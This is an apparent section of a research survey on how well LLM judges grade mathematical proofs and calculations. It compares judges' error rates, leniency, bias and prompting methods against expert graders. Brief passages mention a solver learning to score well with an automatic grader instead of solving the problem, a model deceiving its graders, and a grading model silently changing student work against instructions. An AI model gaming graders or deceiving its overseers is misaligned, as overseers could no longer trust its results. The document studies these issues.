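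Disagreement among experts also limits how closely any judge can match them. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement on research-level problems. Several mathematicians independently graded solutions to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of marks. On a scale from 0 to 3 for overall progress, the two marks were identical in 56.2% of pairs and at most one point apart in 89.6%. The graders agreed in 93.7% of pairs on whether the end result was correct, but in only 66.7% on whether the logic was faulty. Comparing judges with experts is therefore fairer on whether an answer is right than on what is wrong with it.

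### Seven judges on university proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues compared LLM judges' marks with experts' marks in university mathematics. They took 272 problems from textbooks and graduate qualifying exams, covering ten fields from differential equations to graph theory, and reworded them so that models would be less likely to recall a published solution. Five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, tried every problem and produced more than 1,300 proofs.

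Each of the 48 experts had a PhD in mathematics or theoretical computer science, was studying for one, or had taken courses at that level. Where possible, two experts graded each proof, and a third settled disagreements. Experts scored each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof that leaves a minor point unexplained gets 0.9 and passes, while a proof with one small, isolated mistake gets 0.75 and fails. Some of the "wrong" proofs are therefore nearly right, and a judge can accept one by treating its mistake as a missing explanation.

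Seven LLM judges, all released by the end of 2025, graded the same proofs with a marking scheme for each problem. One of them, GPT-5.2 Pro, had drafted the schemes, and the experts had revised them to fit their own criteria. The judges had to give a score before their reasons, which could have put them at a disadvantage because models often do better when they work through a problem before answering. But Gonzalez and colleagues also ran tests that allowed a written analysis, and in those the judges often described a serious flaw and still gave a passing or overly generous score. Asking for a plain pass or fail did not remove the leniency either.

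One problem was to find a function g such that |g|^p has a finite integral for one chosen exponent p and for no other. GPT-5.2 Pro identified that, for one proposed function, the integral was also finite for every smaller exponent, so the function did not meet the requirement. It still gave the solution a mark of 0.5.

The experts passed 67.7% of all proofs. The table compares three of the LLM judges with the experts. The false rejection rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and all the figures in the last two columns, are calculated from the published numbers.

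| Judge | Proofs passed | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy | Share of passed proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 77% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 74% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 61% | 27% |

### One passed proof in six

Someone who uses a judge as a filter sees only the proofs it passes. Out of 100 proofs of the same mixed quality as these, the experts would fail 32.3. GPT-5.2 Pro accepts 38.0% of wrong proofs, so it would pass 0.38 × 32.3 = 12.3 of those. It would pass 74.1 proofs in all, so 12.3/74.1 = 16.6% of the proofs it passes, or about one in six, would be wrong by the experts' standard. That is about half the share that would be wrong without a judge.

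The one-in-six figure depends on how many of the proofs are correct. Experts passed 86.4% of the proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro, the strongest of the five solvers. If GPT-5.2 Pro made errors at the same rates on those proofs, about one in sixteen of the proofs it passed would be wrong. If 20 of 100 proofs were correct, it would pass about 18 correct proofs and 30 wrong ones, so more than three in five of the proofs it passed would be wrong.

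Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, asked GPT-5 to judge 48 model-written proofs for the two hardest problems they had taken from the 2025 USAMO. All 48 proofs had critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41, for an accuracy of 85.4% (the paper misprints this as 87.2%). Its false acceptance rate of 14.6% was far below GPT-5.2 Pro's rate on the university proofs, but all seven proofs it accepted were wrong. A majority vote over five verdicts did not solve the problem.

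A judge's overall pass rate can also hide its errors. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the university proofs, 4.5 points more than the experts' 67.7%. For every 100 proofs, it passed 12.8 that the experts failed and failed 8.3 that they passed. About 21 verdicts were therefore wrong, but the two kinds of error largely cancelled in the pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro had a larger gap of 6.4 points but got only about 18 verdicts per 100 wrong, so a benchmark builder who compared only pass rates would choose the less accurate judge.

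Counting identical scores can mislead in a similar way. Llama 4 Maverick gave exactly the experts' score to 48.8% of the proofs, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's 46.1%. But most of the proofs were good, so a judge that tends to give high scores will often match the experts by default. Llama 4 Maverick scored 42.5% of the proofs higher than the experts did and only 8.7% lower.

Jain and colleagues (2025) found the same imbalance in LLM judges in general. The judges recognized more than 96% of valid answers but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A judge with those rates would have a balanced accuracy of about 60%, only ten points higher than a judge that accepts every answer. Gonzalez and colleagues see their results as confirmation, but of the three judges in the table, only Llama 4 Maverick comes close to this pattern. GPT-5.2 Pro rejected 62% of the wrong proofs, which is much better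 but still too few for anyone who needs to rely on a single pass.

### Generous in combinatorics, harsh in complex analysis

The gap between the judges' marks and the experts' varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks averaged 0.36 higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's marks averaged 0.14 lower than the experts', and Grok 4's averaged 0.15 lower.

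Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to the kind of proof each field requires. A combinatorics proof often has to construct something new, such as a one-to-one matching between two sets, and the judges seem to give credit for constructions that look rigorous but fail. In complex analysis, experts accept routine steps in standard integrals without comment, while some judges take off marks when a solution doesn't spell them out.

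Part of the pattern could also arise if a judge made errors at the same rates in every field. With DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates, a judge would pass about 83% of proofs in a field where 90% are right, which would look harsh, and about 59% in a field where 40% are right, which would look generous. The solvers did in fact do poorly in combinatorics, where experts passed only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's, and very well in complex analysis.

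This effect is probably too small to explain the whole gap in complex analysis, since a falsely rejected proof usually loses only part of its score. But that gap may be based on few problems. Only six of the 214 problems that the researchers could classify in a check for online solutions were in complex analysis.

The judges also graded every proof with a stricter marking scheme, which penalized the use of advanced theorems that a student on the course could not use without proof. This made almost no difference for GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores had been closest to the experts' overall. The correlation between its scores and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and the average difference rose from 0.13 to 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that a judge's own standards for a good proof largely override such instructions.

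The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the experts kept to the original scheme, so a judge that followed the stricter one perfectly would have moved away from their marks. The error rates suggest that some judges did respond to the stricter instructions. GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 34.4% of wrong proofs, down from 38.0%, and DeepSeek-V3 accepted 35.1%, down from 39.6%. Both also rejected more of the proofs that the experts had passed, so their balanced accuracy hardly changed. Llama 4 Maverick remained very lenient.

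| Judge, with the stricter scheme | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 62% |

Five of the seven judges had balanced accuracies within three points of each other. They differed more in how their errors were split between false acceptances and false rejections. Some judges gave higher scores to proofs with denser notation, and several accepted purported proofs of false statements.

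### From olympiad scores inflated 22-fold to near-human agreement

LLM judges of competition proofs did much worse in early 2025. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had 11 models attempt each of the six 2025 USAMO problems four times. Two experts graded each solution. Three LLM judges then graded the same solutions, with access to the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer.

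The experts' marks averaged 4.6 out of 42 points across the 11 models. The LLM judges' averages were higher, at 9.4 for o4-mini, 17.5 for Claude 3.7 and 18.7 for o3-mini. The inflation was largest when o3-mini graded its own solutions. It gave them 19.5 points, about 22 times the experts' 0.9. Nearly all the solutions were bad, so the judges had far more room to be too generous than too harsh.

Subtracting a fixed amount from these scores would not have made them match the experts', because the rankings also differed. QwQ, a model from Alibaba, received o3-mini's highest score, 23.8 points, but the experts gave it 1.2 points, close to the bottom of their ranking.

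Later in 2025, *The Open Proof Corpus* reported much better results. Its researchers tested LLM judges on 292 competition proofs that humans had marked correct or incorrect. GPT-5's verdicts matched the human ones on 89.3% of the proofs, or 90.8% when the researchers took the majority of five verdicts per proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched on 85.4% and o4-mini on 83.8%. GPT-5's figures are close to the 90.4% agreement between human graders, so the researchers describe the best judges as human-level.

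Only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a judge that failed every one would have agreed with the humans 64% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with them less often than that, at 61.4%. GPT-5 disagreed with the humans on 10.7% of the proofs, so even if every disagreement was a false acceptance, its false acceptance rate was at most 10.7/64, or about 17%.

The human verdicts contain errors too. With the estimated human error rate of 5%, the same kind of calculation as before can estimate GPT-5's own error rate e:

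0.95(1 − e) + 0.05e = 0.893,

which gives e of about 6%. If GPT-5 and the humans make their errors independently, GPT-5 was almost as reliable as one human grader.

The corpus's researchers give several reasons why their judges did so much better than those of Petrov and colleagues. The models were newer, there were more problems, and the judges only had to pass or fail a proof instead of awarding points. The researchers also put considerable effort into writing clear prompts. When they trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on 1,733 proofs with human verdicts, its agreement rose from 70.7% to 83.8%.

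The good results carried over only partly to university problems. On 560 proofs for the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, GPT-5's agreement with human graders was 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 70.9%. The newly trained model reached 75.0%, only three points above the version without the extra training. These results fit the high false acceptance rates that Gonzalez and colleagues found at university level, although their pass mark also made the task harder, since a single small mistake was enough to fail a proof.

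In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 model solutions to 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts marked the solutions from 0 to 7, and the researchers converted the marks into four labels: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. They balanced the set so that each label applies to roughly a quarter of the solutions, which means a judge that gives every solution the same label scores only about 25%. The labels also test whether a judge can tell a complete proof from one with a minor error, which the judges of university proofs had trouble doing.

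The same researchers built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reference solution and detailed marking guidelines. Its scores correlated with the experts' scores across a range of models. They still used expert marks for all their main results on proofs because they did not consider the grader a full substitute.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between this kind of automatic grading and human judgments. Its researchers built a system for solving olympiad problems and also had olympiad medalists, problem writers and mathematicians grade two full sets of its proofs, one made with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro. The experts' marks were close to the automatic scores, which they had not seen. The researchers warn that automatic grading can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. They suggest that a gap between automatic and human scores may be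 a sign that a system has learned to get high marks from the automatic grader instead of solving the problem.

A high correlation with experts' marks is good evidence that a judge can rank models. It is weaker evidence that the judge's marks on individual proofs are accurate, since a judge that gave every proof two points more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

### Do judges favor their own family?

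Many LLM judges grade proofs by models from their own company, and a bias toward those models would distort comparisons between companies. Petrov and colleagues found a large bias in OpenAI's o4-mini, which gave solutions by OpenAI models 41.3% more points than other solutions after allowing for the experts' marks. By the same measure, Claude 3.7, which is not an OpenAI model, gave OpenAI models' solutions 8.1% more points, and OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer.

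Gonzalez and colleagues found that their newer judges had almost no bias toward proofs from their own model family. They compared scores for the same and different families, accounting for proof quality and each judge's general strictness. The largest effect was an extra 0.033 for Gemini on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was slightly negative for the Claude, GPT and DeepSeek families.

A judge can also be worse at finding its own mistakes without deliberately or systematically marking its own work more leniently. In the Open Proof Corpus, three of the four models tested were least accurate on their own proofs. o3 had the lowest accuracy, judging 76.9% of its own proofs correctly. The margins of error are about five points, so the individual differences are uncertain. Still, a model that made a false step when writing a proof might well accept the same step when grading it, so using a judge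 from another model family is an easy precaution.

### What a reference solution changes

According to Gonzalez and colleagues' summary, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that a judge fails on problems it cannot solve itself. If lack of ability is the main obstacle, a reference solution should help a great deal, because it gives the judge the right result and a valid way of reaching it.

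Reference solutions helped little on competition proofs. The corpus's researchers gave eight judges the official solution along with the proof. GPT-5's agreement with the human verdicts went from 89.3% to 89.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 85.4% to 82.7%, and o3's rose from 83.1% to 85.9%. The weakest judge, a small open model, gained the most, rising from 70.7% to 75.4%. This would be expected if references mainly help judges that can't solve the problem, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Mahdavi and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a correct solution when it judged the 48 flawed proofs, but this did not fix the problem of false acceptances.

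A reference helps most when the error changes the final result, as Yeadon and colleagues found in their physics experiment. Proofs often have no final answer to compare, and a correct proof can take a different route from the reference, so a judge that finds a difference still has to decide whether it is an error.

A judge can sometimes reject a bad proof of a problem that it could not solve. In tests by Luong and colleagues, GPT-5 earned 19.0% of the points on the 2025 USAMO, or 8 out of 42, so it solved at most one of the six problems completely. Yet it rejected 41 of the 48 flawed proofs for two of those problems. A judge needs only one false step to reject a proof, and finding that step can be easier than finding a proof, but accepting a correct proof for good reasons requires being satisfied with every step. Since none of the 48 proofs was correct, the test doesn't show whether GPT-5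 would have recognized a correct one.

A model that solves problems well may still judge solutions poorly. Gemini 3.0 Pro was the best solver in the university test, but as a judge it accepted 41.1% of wrong proofs under the stricter scheme. Chernyshev and colleagues found a similar mismatch in calculation problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.3% of their text-only problems and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved 89.2%, but as judges, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 7.8% of wrong solutions and Gemini accepted 29.2%. Both were given the correct answer, so the difference must come from something other than solving ability, such as how readily each model treats two different answers as equivalent.

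### Calculations with a known answer

LLM judges do best when a solution ends in a short result that they can compare with a known one. Luong and colleagues compared a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge with human graders on 800 short answers to olympiad problems. The judge accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 correct ones. It did not assess the reasoning, so it would have accepted a lucky guess.

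Chernyshev and colleagues made the comparison harder by choosing 271 of their university problems that experts considered difficult to grade. They collected four model solutions to each and gave judges the reference answer. In one of their university problems, the student has to find when a particle moving along a line speeds up and when it slows down. The correct answer includes the interval from 0 to 1/2. A student who writes −1 to 1/2 has done the calculus correctly but forgotten that time starts at zero. A judge has to recognize that this answer is not equivalent to the correct one.

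The two best judges in that test were OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. o1 had a false acceptance rate of 11.4% and a false rejection rate of 8.6%, while o3-mini's rates were 9.8% and 11.0%. Both judges balanced the two kinds of error much better than the ones that graded university proofs, even though the researchers had picked hard cases and the models were older.

Some judges' scores depended on the wording of the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an F1 score of 69.8% when the prompt only told it to think step by step, and 81.5% when the prompt listed the steps to follow. The o1 and o3-mini models scored nearly the same with both prompts. A poor score for an older judge may therefore partly reflect a poor prompt. All judges tended to do better on solutions by a Llama model than on those by a Qwen model. For o1, the F1 score was 94.4% on the Llama solutions and 86.1% on the Qwen solutions. A judge's error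 rate on one model's answers is therefore an unreliable guide to its error rate on another's.

Grading students' written work is a different test because the judge has to read handwriting and award partial credit. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, used GPT-4.1-mini to transcribe and grade calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. Across 3,945 answers, the AI's scores were on average 0.40 points lower than those of teaching assistants. Depending on the quiz, 68% to 86% of its scores were within one point of the assistant's. Sample questions in the paper were worth three or four points, so one point can be a quarter or a third of the marks.

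The AI was harsher than the assistants, even though the researchers had it grade some of the harder quizzes with two marking schemes and keep the higher score. Some of the harshness came from misread handwriting, and some of the large gaps came from lenient assistants. In fewer than 2% of the samples, GPT-4.1-mini silently fixed students' mathematical errors during transcription, despite an instruction not to correct anything, so those errors were missing from the text it graded.

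More than 20 reviewers, from high-school students to graduate students, also checked the AI's scores and feedback on 3,851 answers. They considered 79.8% of the evaluations fully correct, 9.6% acceptable and 10.7% incorrect. The reviewers saw the AI's evaluations while forming their own opinions, which may have made them agree more often. Yu and colleagues did not separate right answers from wrong ones, so their figures don't give a false acceptance rate.

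Apart from bad transcriptions, the reviewers found two main kinds of error. The AI took marks off correct solutions that used a method not in the marking scheme. It was also too lenient with explanations that followed the scheme's steps but contained incorrect reasoning. In both cases, the AI seems to have given too much weight to how closely the work resembled the expected solution.

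## Whether LLM judges find a mistake known to be there

An LLM judge can reject a wrong answer without finding the mistake in it. Given the series with −5/24 in it, a judge might reject the answer because the writer never discussed convergence. This would count as a success in a comparison with experts' verdicts. But the judge's comment would point the writer to the wrong line, and the judge would probably reject the correct series too, since that answer doesn't discuss convergence either. Most of the students who rejected the flawed proof in Alcock and Weber's experiment also did so without a sound reason.

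Researchers can detect such lucky rejections by comparing the judge's complaint with the actual mistake. To do this, they must know where the mistake is, either because they planted it or because someone has marked the first false step. A judge that finds the mistake may still give an unfair mark, as the generous judges of university proofs did.

### Failing an answer for the wrong reason

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges reject a flawed solution and how often they name the right error. Its mathematical test used questions with expert-written solutions from TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, physics, engineering, computer science and finance. A version of GPT-4 put one error into each solution, and the researchers reviewed and revised the results by hand. This left 95 flawed solutions, which they mixed with 95 correct ones. A Claude model then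 decided whether each judge's description of the first error matched the recorded one.

| Judge | Flawed solutions rejected | Planted error named | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9% | 74.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.7% | 64.2% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.7% | 57.9% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 48.4% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.2% | 52.2% | 28.9% |

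The best judge, o3-mini, rejected 94 of the 95 flawed solutions but named the planted error in only 71, so it rejected at least 23 for some other reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected almost as many flawed solutions as its successor, but it also rejected nearly half of the correct ones. Some of its apparent successes probably came from a general tendency to reject solutions.

A judge may find the error even when its description doesn't match the recorded one, because it described a consequence of the error on a later line or because the Claude model compared the descriptions badly. To estimate how often this happens, Recchia and colleagues gave a model the correct and flawed versions side by side. Its description of the first error matched the recorded one in 92.6% of cases. So imperfect matching could explain only about 7 of the 25 percentage points that o3-mini lost.

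The gap was wider on 191 science questions for which experts, most of them with PhDs, had tried to make the errors subtle enough to deceive a non-expert. On these, o3-mini rejected 95.8% of the flawed solutions and named the error in 61.8%. It also rejected 44.5% of the correct solutions. All five judges date from early 2025 or before, so current models probably find more of the errors.

### Pointing to the first wrong step

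Locating a mistake can be hard for an LLM judge even when the solution is known to contain one. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models from 2024 solutions that were all wrong and asked for the number of the first wrong step. They used 1,002 solutions to grade-school word problems and 2,077 solutions, averaging about 13 steps each, to harder problems. Annotators had marked where each solution first went wrong, and none of the mistakes were planted.

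GPT-4o found the step with the mistake in 54.5% of the grade-school solutions and 39.3% of the harder ones, compared with 18.3% and 9.5% for picking a step at random. When it was also given a correct reference solution, its rates rose to 63.6% and 43.7%, so it still missed the step in more than a third of the grade-school solutions.

One obstacle is that the reference may solve the problem differently from the student. If the student solves an equation for x while the reference multiplies three numbers, no line of one matches a line of the other. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first rewrite the reference to follow the student's approach, changing only what the student got wrong. On the harder problems, this raised GPT-4o's success rate to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 405B gained more, rising from 24.1% with no reference to 39.5% with the original reference and 47.9% with the rewritten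 one.

How closely the reference resembled the student's work was the best predictor of whether a model found the error. The model's ability to solve the problem itself hardly mattered. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which Alibaba trained specially for mathematics, solved most of the problems, but its success rate at finding errors in the grade-school solutions fell from 45.0% with no reference to 30.4% with one, and to 19.1%, about the level of chance, after rewriting. When it tried to correct a student's solution, it often left the mistake in place and added false deductions later to reach the known answer. In one case, it handled the same step correctly when it solved the problem from scratch.

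The results also varied with the kind of mistake. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to point to a step well after the misunderstanding, possibly because a misreading can produce several mutually consistent lines before anything looks wrong.

### Errors matched to lost points

Ospanov and colleagues also wanted to know roughly what mark each flawed proof deserved, so they drew a target mark from 0 to 7 for each of their 48 olympiad solutions and planted errors to match it. One of the six problems, for example, is to prove that if n is odd and large enough, every digit of n^k written in base 2n is greater than a given number d. The marking scheme gives one point for a formula for the digits. Since the rest of the proof depends on that formula, an error in it can lose later points too.

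The 71 recorded errors included 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors such as a wrong construction, and only 8 calculation slips. Finding most of them therefore required judging whether one statement follows from another, rather than redoing the arithmetic.

No judge reached the 0.70 weighted kappa the researchers considered acceptable, even with a reference solution and marking scheme. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closest, at 0.69, when they averaged 16 of its marks per solution. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the highest kappa was 0.53, compared with 0.76 between the two experts.

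Most judges were too generous when they had the marking scheme. On a 7-point scale, GPT-5's marks averaged about 1 point too high, Gemini 3 Pro's 1.4 and GPT-4o's 3.1. Without the scheme, GPT-5 marked 0.6 points too low on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also too harsh, but Gemini 3 Pro was still too generous. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that small models use the scheme as a checklist and give most of the points for a line if the proof contains text that seems to match it. A planted error usually leaves that text in place. The AI grader of handwritten calculus quizzes had a similar fault.

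Judges did better when they had to argue for low marks as well as high ones. In a method called MABGrader, a model writes a justification for every mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair each justification is, checking the most promising marks more often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average overmarking from 1.4 points to 0.3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the strongest judge, barely improved.

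The test compares only marks, so a judge that misses a three-point error and wrongly takes three points off a sound step would still give the same mark as the experts. It also covers only 48 solutions to six problems. Marks from single runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a correlation of 0.66 with the experts' marks, with a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.80 for a sample of 48. The experts' correlation with each other was 0.89, with an interval that starts at about 0.81, so the gap between this judge and the experts is probably real. The order of the leading judges is much less certain, and the results could differ on another olympiad.

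### Repeating a false step or repairing it

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, read LLM judges' explanations to see how they overlooked errors in olympiad proofs that models had written and humans had marked. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller models with public weights as judges, without giving them a reference solution or marking scheme. A proof counted as correct only if it had full marks.

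Balanced accuracy, averaged over three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more wrong proofs. Their false acceptance rate, which Naik and colleagues call the "false negative" rate, averaged 13.3 points higher than that of the two larger models. The two groups' false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

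The researchers found two common ways of missing an error, and all the models did both. One was to restate the false step as if it were valid, without testing it. For example, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, passed a proof that combined inequalities invalidly. A simple mistake of this kind is to conclude from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d. With 1 < 2 and 0 < 5, this would give 1 < −3.

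In other cases the judge supplied an argument that the proof lacked. GPT-OSS-120B invented the missing justification for an incomplete case analysis and passed the proof without mentioning the gap. Substituting numbers can expose a false inequality but not this kind of gap, because the claim may be true even though the proof fails to establish it. A more capable model may be more prone to this error, since it can fill more gaps.

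Mathematicians fill gaps too, as Weber's participants did, and this is a normal part of reading mathematics. It becomes a grading error when the writer had to prove the missing piece. The judge then has to distinguish the written parts of the argument from those it has added.

### Twelve prompts and a vote

A judge that misses an error under ordinary instructions may still be able to find it under better ones. Naik and colleagues tested this on 140 flawed proofs from Luong and colleagues' IMO-GradingBench. The human markers had not recorded where the errors were, so GPT-5 Mini located them using a correct proof and the marking guidelines. The researchers then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write and revise prompts to maximize the number of proofs in which at least one prompt led GPT-OSS-120B to the recorded error.

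The search produced 12 prompts. One tells the judge to look for a counterexample to every lemma in the proof, and another tells it to list the premises of each step and check that the conclusion follows. A prompt called Proof Repair uses the judge's habit of filling gaps. It asks the judge to fix the proof and to reject it if it needed any fixes.

With the 12 prompts combined, GPT-OSS-120B found all but 3 of the 140 errors (all but 5, according to the paper's introduction). With only the strictest prompt, which told it to assume that the proof was wrong, it found just 108. With the same 12 prompts, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B found errors in 137 of the proofs and Qwen3.5-35B in 90, and about 85% of those errors matched the recorded ones. So the small models could find many errors that they missed under a general prompt.

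The figure of 137 out of 140 is less reliable than it looks. GPT-5 Mini had identified the errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of its 140 annotations. GPT-OSS-120B itself judged whether the errors it reported matched those annotations. Claude Code also had access to the same 140 proofs while improving the prompts, which makes a high score easier to reach.

A count of errors found also doesn't show how often a judge rejects correct proofs. Individual prompts from this set wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, and combining prompts makes the problem worse if a single objection is enough to fail a proof. For example, if 12 prompts each wrongly rejected 10% of correct proofs, independently of one another, about 72% of correct proofs (1 − 0.9^12) would fail.

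Voting reduces these false rejections. In a second search, Claude Code looked for the prompts and voting rule that gave the best balanced accuracy. The resulting method calls the judge 12 times, running one general prompt five times and seven specialized prompts once each. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favorable, so five rejections fail it. Under the same assumption of independent 10% errors, fewer than 1% of correct proofs would fail. A flawed proof that each call had a 60% chance of rejecting would still fail about 94% of the time.

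Real verdicts are not independent, because an error that is hard to see under one prompt is often hard to see under another. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B with voting had false acceptance and false rejection rates of 14% each. The set included the 200 proofs used to tune the method, so these rates may be slightly too low. The method also helped on other proofs and with other models. On ProofBench, a separate collection, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict three times in a row rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

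The varied prompts did better than running the best single prompt 12 times and taking a vote. The improvement therefore did not come only from the extra computation, which is about 12 times as much per verdict. One long prompt with all the instructions did about as well as an ordinary prompt. At least for olympiad proofs, then, giving each call its own narrow task helps even when the number of calls stays the same, which the study of inequality proofs had left open.

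### A right answer with faulty reasoning

A correct final answer makes faulty reasoning much easier to miss. Yeadon and colleagues had seen signs of this in a small set of physics solutions. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), a collection of 1,001 solutions to school and competition problems that have correct answers but faulty reasoning. They took correct solutions and either removed a necessary step, shuffled the steps, deleted from the question a fact the solution relied on, or had a model replace the working with a circular argument.

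Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3. The instructions reserved 3 for flawless work and included examples of solutions that should lose marks for misordered steps or invented premises. The researchers counted a flawed solution as detected if it scored below 3. Detection rates ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5 at 51.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.9%. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems.

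The same models were very good at rejecting solutions with wrong final answers. In one test, Sun and colleagues had a model write 240 wrong solutions in the style of the correct ones, so that style would not reveal the errors. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 99.6%. A judge can reject these solutions just by comparing final answers, but that method leads it to pass the solutions in VAIR.

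To test whether four open-weight models were passing flawed solutions because the final answer was right, the researchers took flawed solutions that each model had passed and raised the final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them. The result was similar when the researchers altered only the model's internal representation of the answer, not the text. So the models had passed many of these solutions because the answer was right. But changing the answer also introduces a new error, since the last line no longer follows from the working, so a rejection does not prove that the judge found the original flaw.

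It is debatable whether all the VAIR flaws deserve a lower mark. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The damaged solution gives the 40 miles remaining after the first stop and then the answer, 25, but omits the step 40 − 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission, called it minor and gave full marks. Many teachers would do the same, although the instructions called for stricter grading. All the models did poorly on missing steps, and many did poorly on shuffled steps, where every statement may be true.

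The LLM judges detected most of the circular arguments, even though the model that wrote them had been instructed to sound confident and learned. In the exceptions, judges again filled gaps in the solutions. One question concerns a collection of 60 toy vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to assert that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the writer with the equation t + 2t = 60, which the solution did not contain. The error is partly understandable because the solution does mention that 20 and its double make 60, but this only checks the answer and doesn't derive it.

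The gap between solving and grading was smaller for people than for the models. Sun and colleagues recruited 195 American adults, who solved 80.8% of the problems in their version of the test and detected 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. They wrongly marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions. Their false acceptance rate of about 25% was lower than that of most of the models, but the comparison favors people because they had only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on them. Like the models, people had the most trouble with missing steps, and their accuracy on those was close to chance.

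### Planted mistakes and natural ones

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may not be typical of natural ones, the objection that Yeadon and colleagues raised. In particular, a model trying to deceive its graders might make different kinds of mistakes from those a researcher would think to insert.

Some planted errors are easier to detect than others. Ospanov and colleagues compared their 48 solutions, in which people had planted the errors, with 48 solutions to the same six problems in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted them. The judges' kappa was on average 0.07 higher on Claude's set, so the human-planted errors were somewhat harder to grade. Judges that did well on one set also tended to do well on the other.

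An experimenter who plants an error in a solution knows where it is but may misjudge how many marks the solution should lose for it. When experts marked 50 of the solutions in which Claude had planted errors, their marks matched the intended ones in 67% of cases and differed by three or more points in 10%.

A planted error also leaves most of the original solution intact, so a judge with the reference solution can compare the two side by side. This is harder when a solution takes a different approach from the reference. Srivatsa and colleagues found that a reference helped most models more when it followed the student's approach, so tests with planted errors may overestimate how much a reference helps in practice. However, planted errors may be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers often choose subtle errors on purpose, while many natural errors are crude.

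GPT-4o was tested on both planted and natural errors. It named the planted error in 52.2% of the TheoremQA solutions. In the test with natural errors, it found the first error in 54.5% of the grade-school solutions and 39.3% of the harder ones. These rates don't suggest that planted errors are much easier or harder to find than natural ones. But the two tests used different problems, and GPT-4o was told that every solution was wrong only in the test with natural errors.

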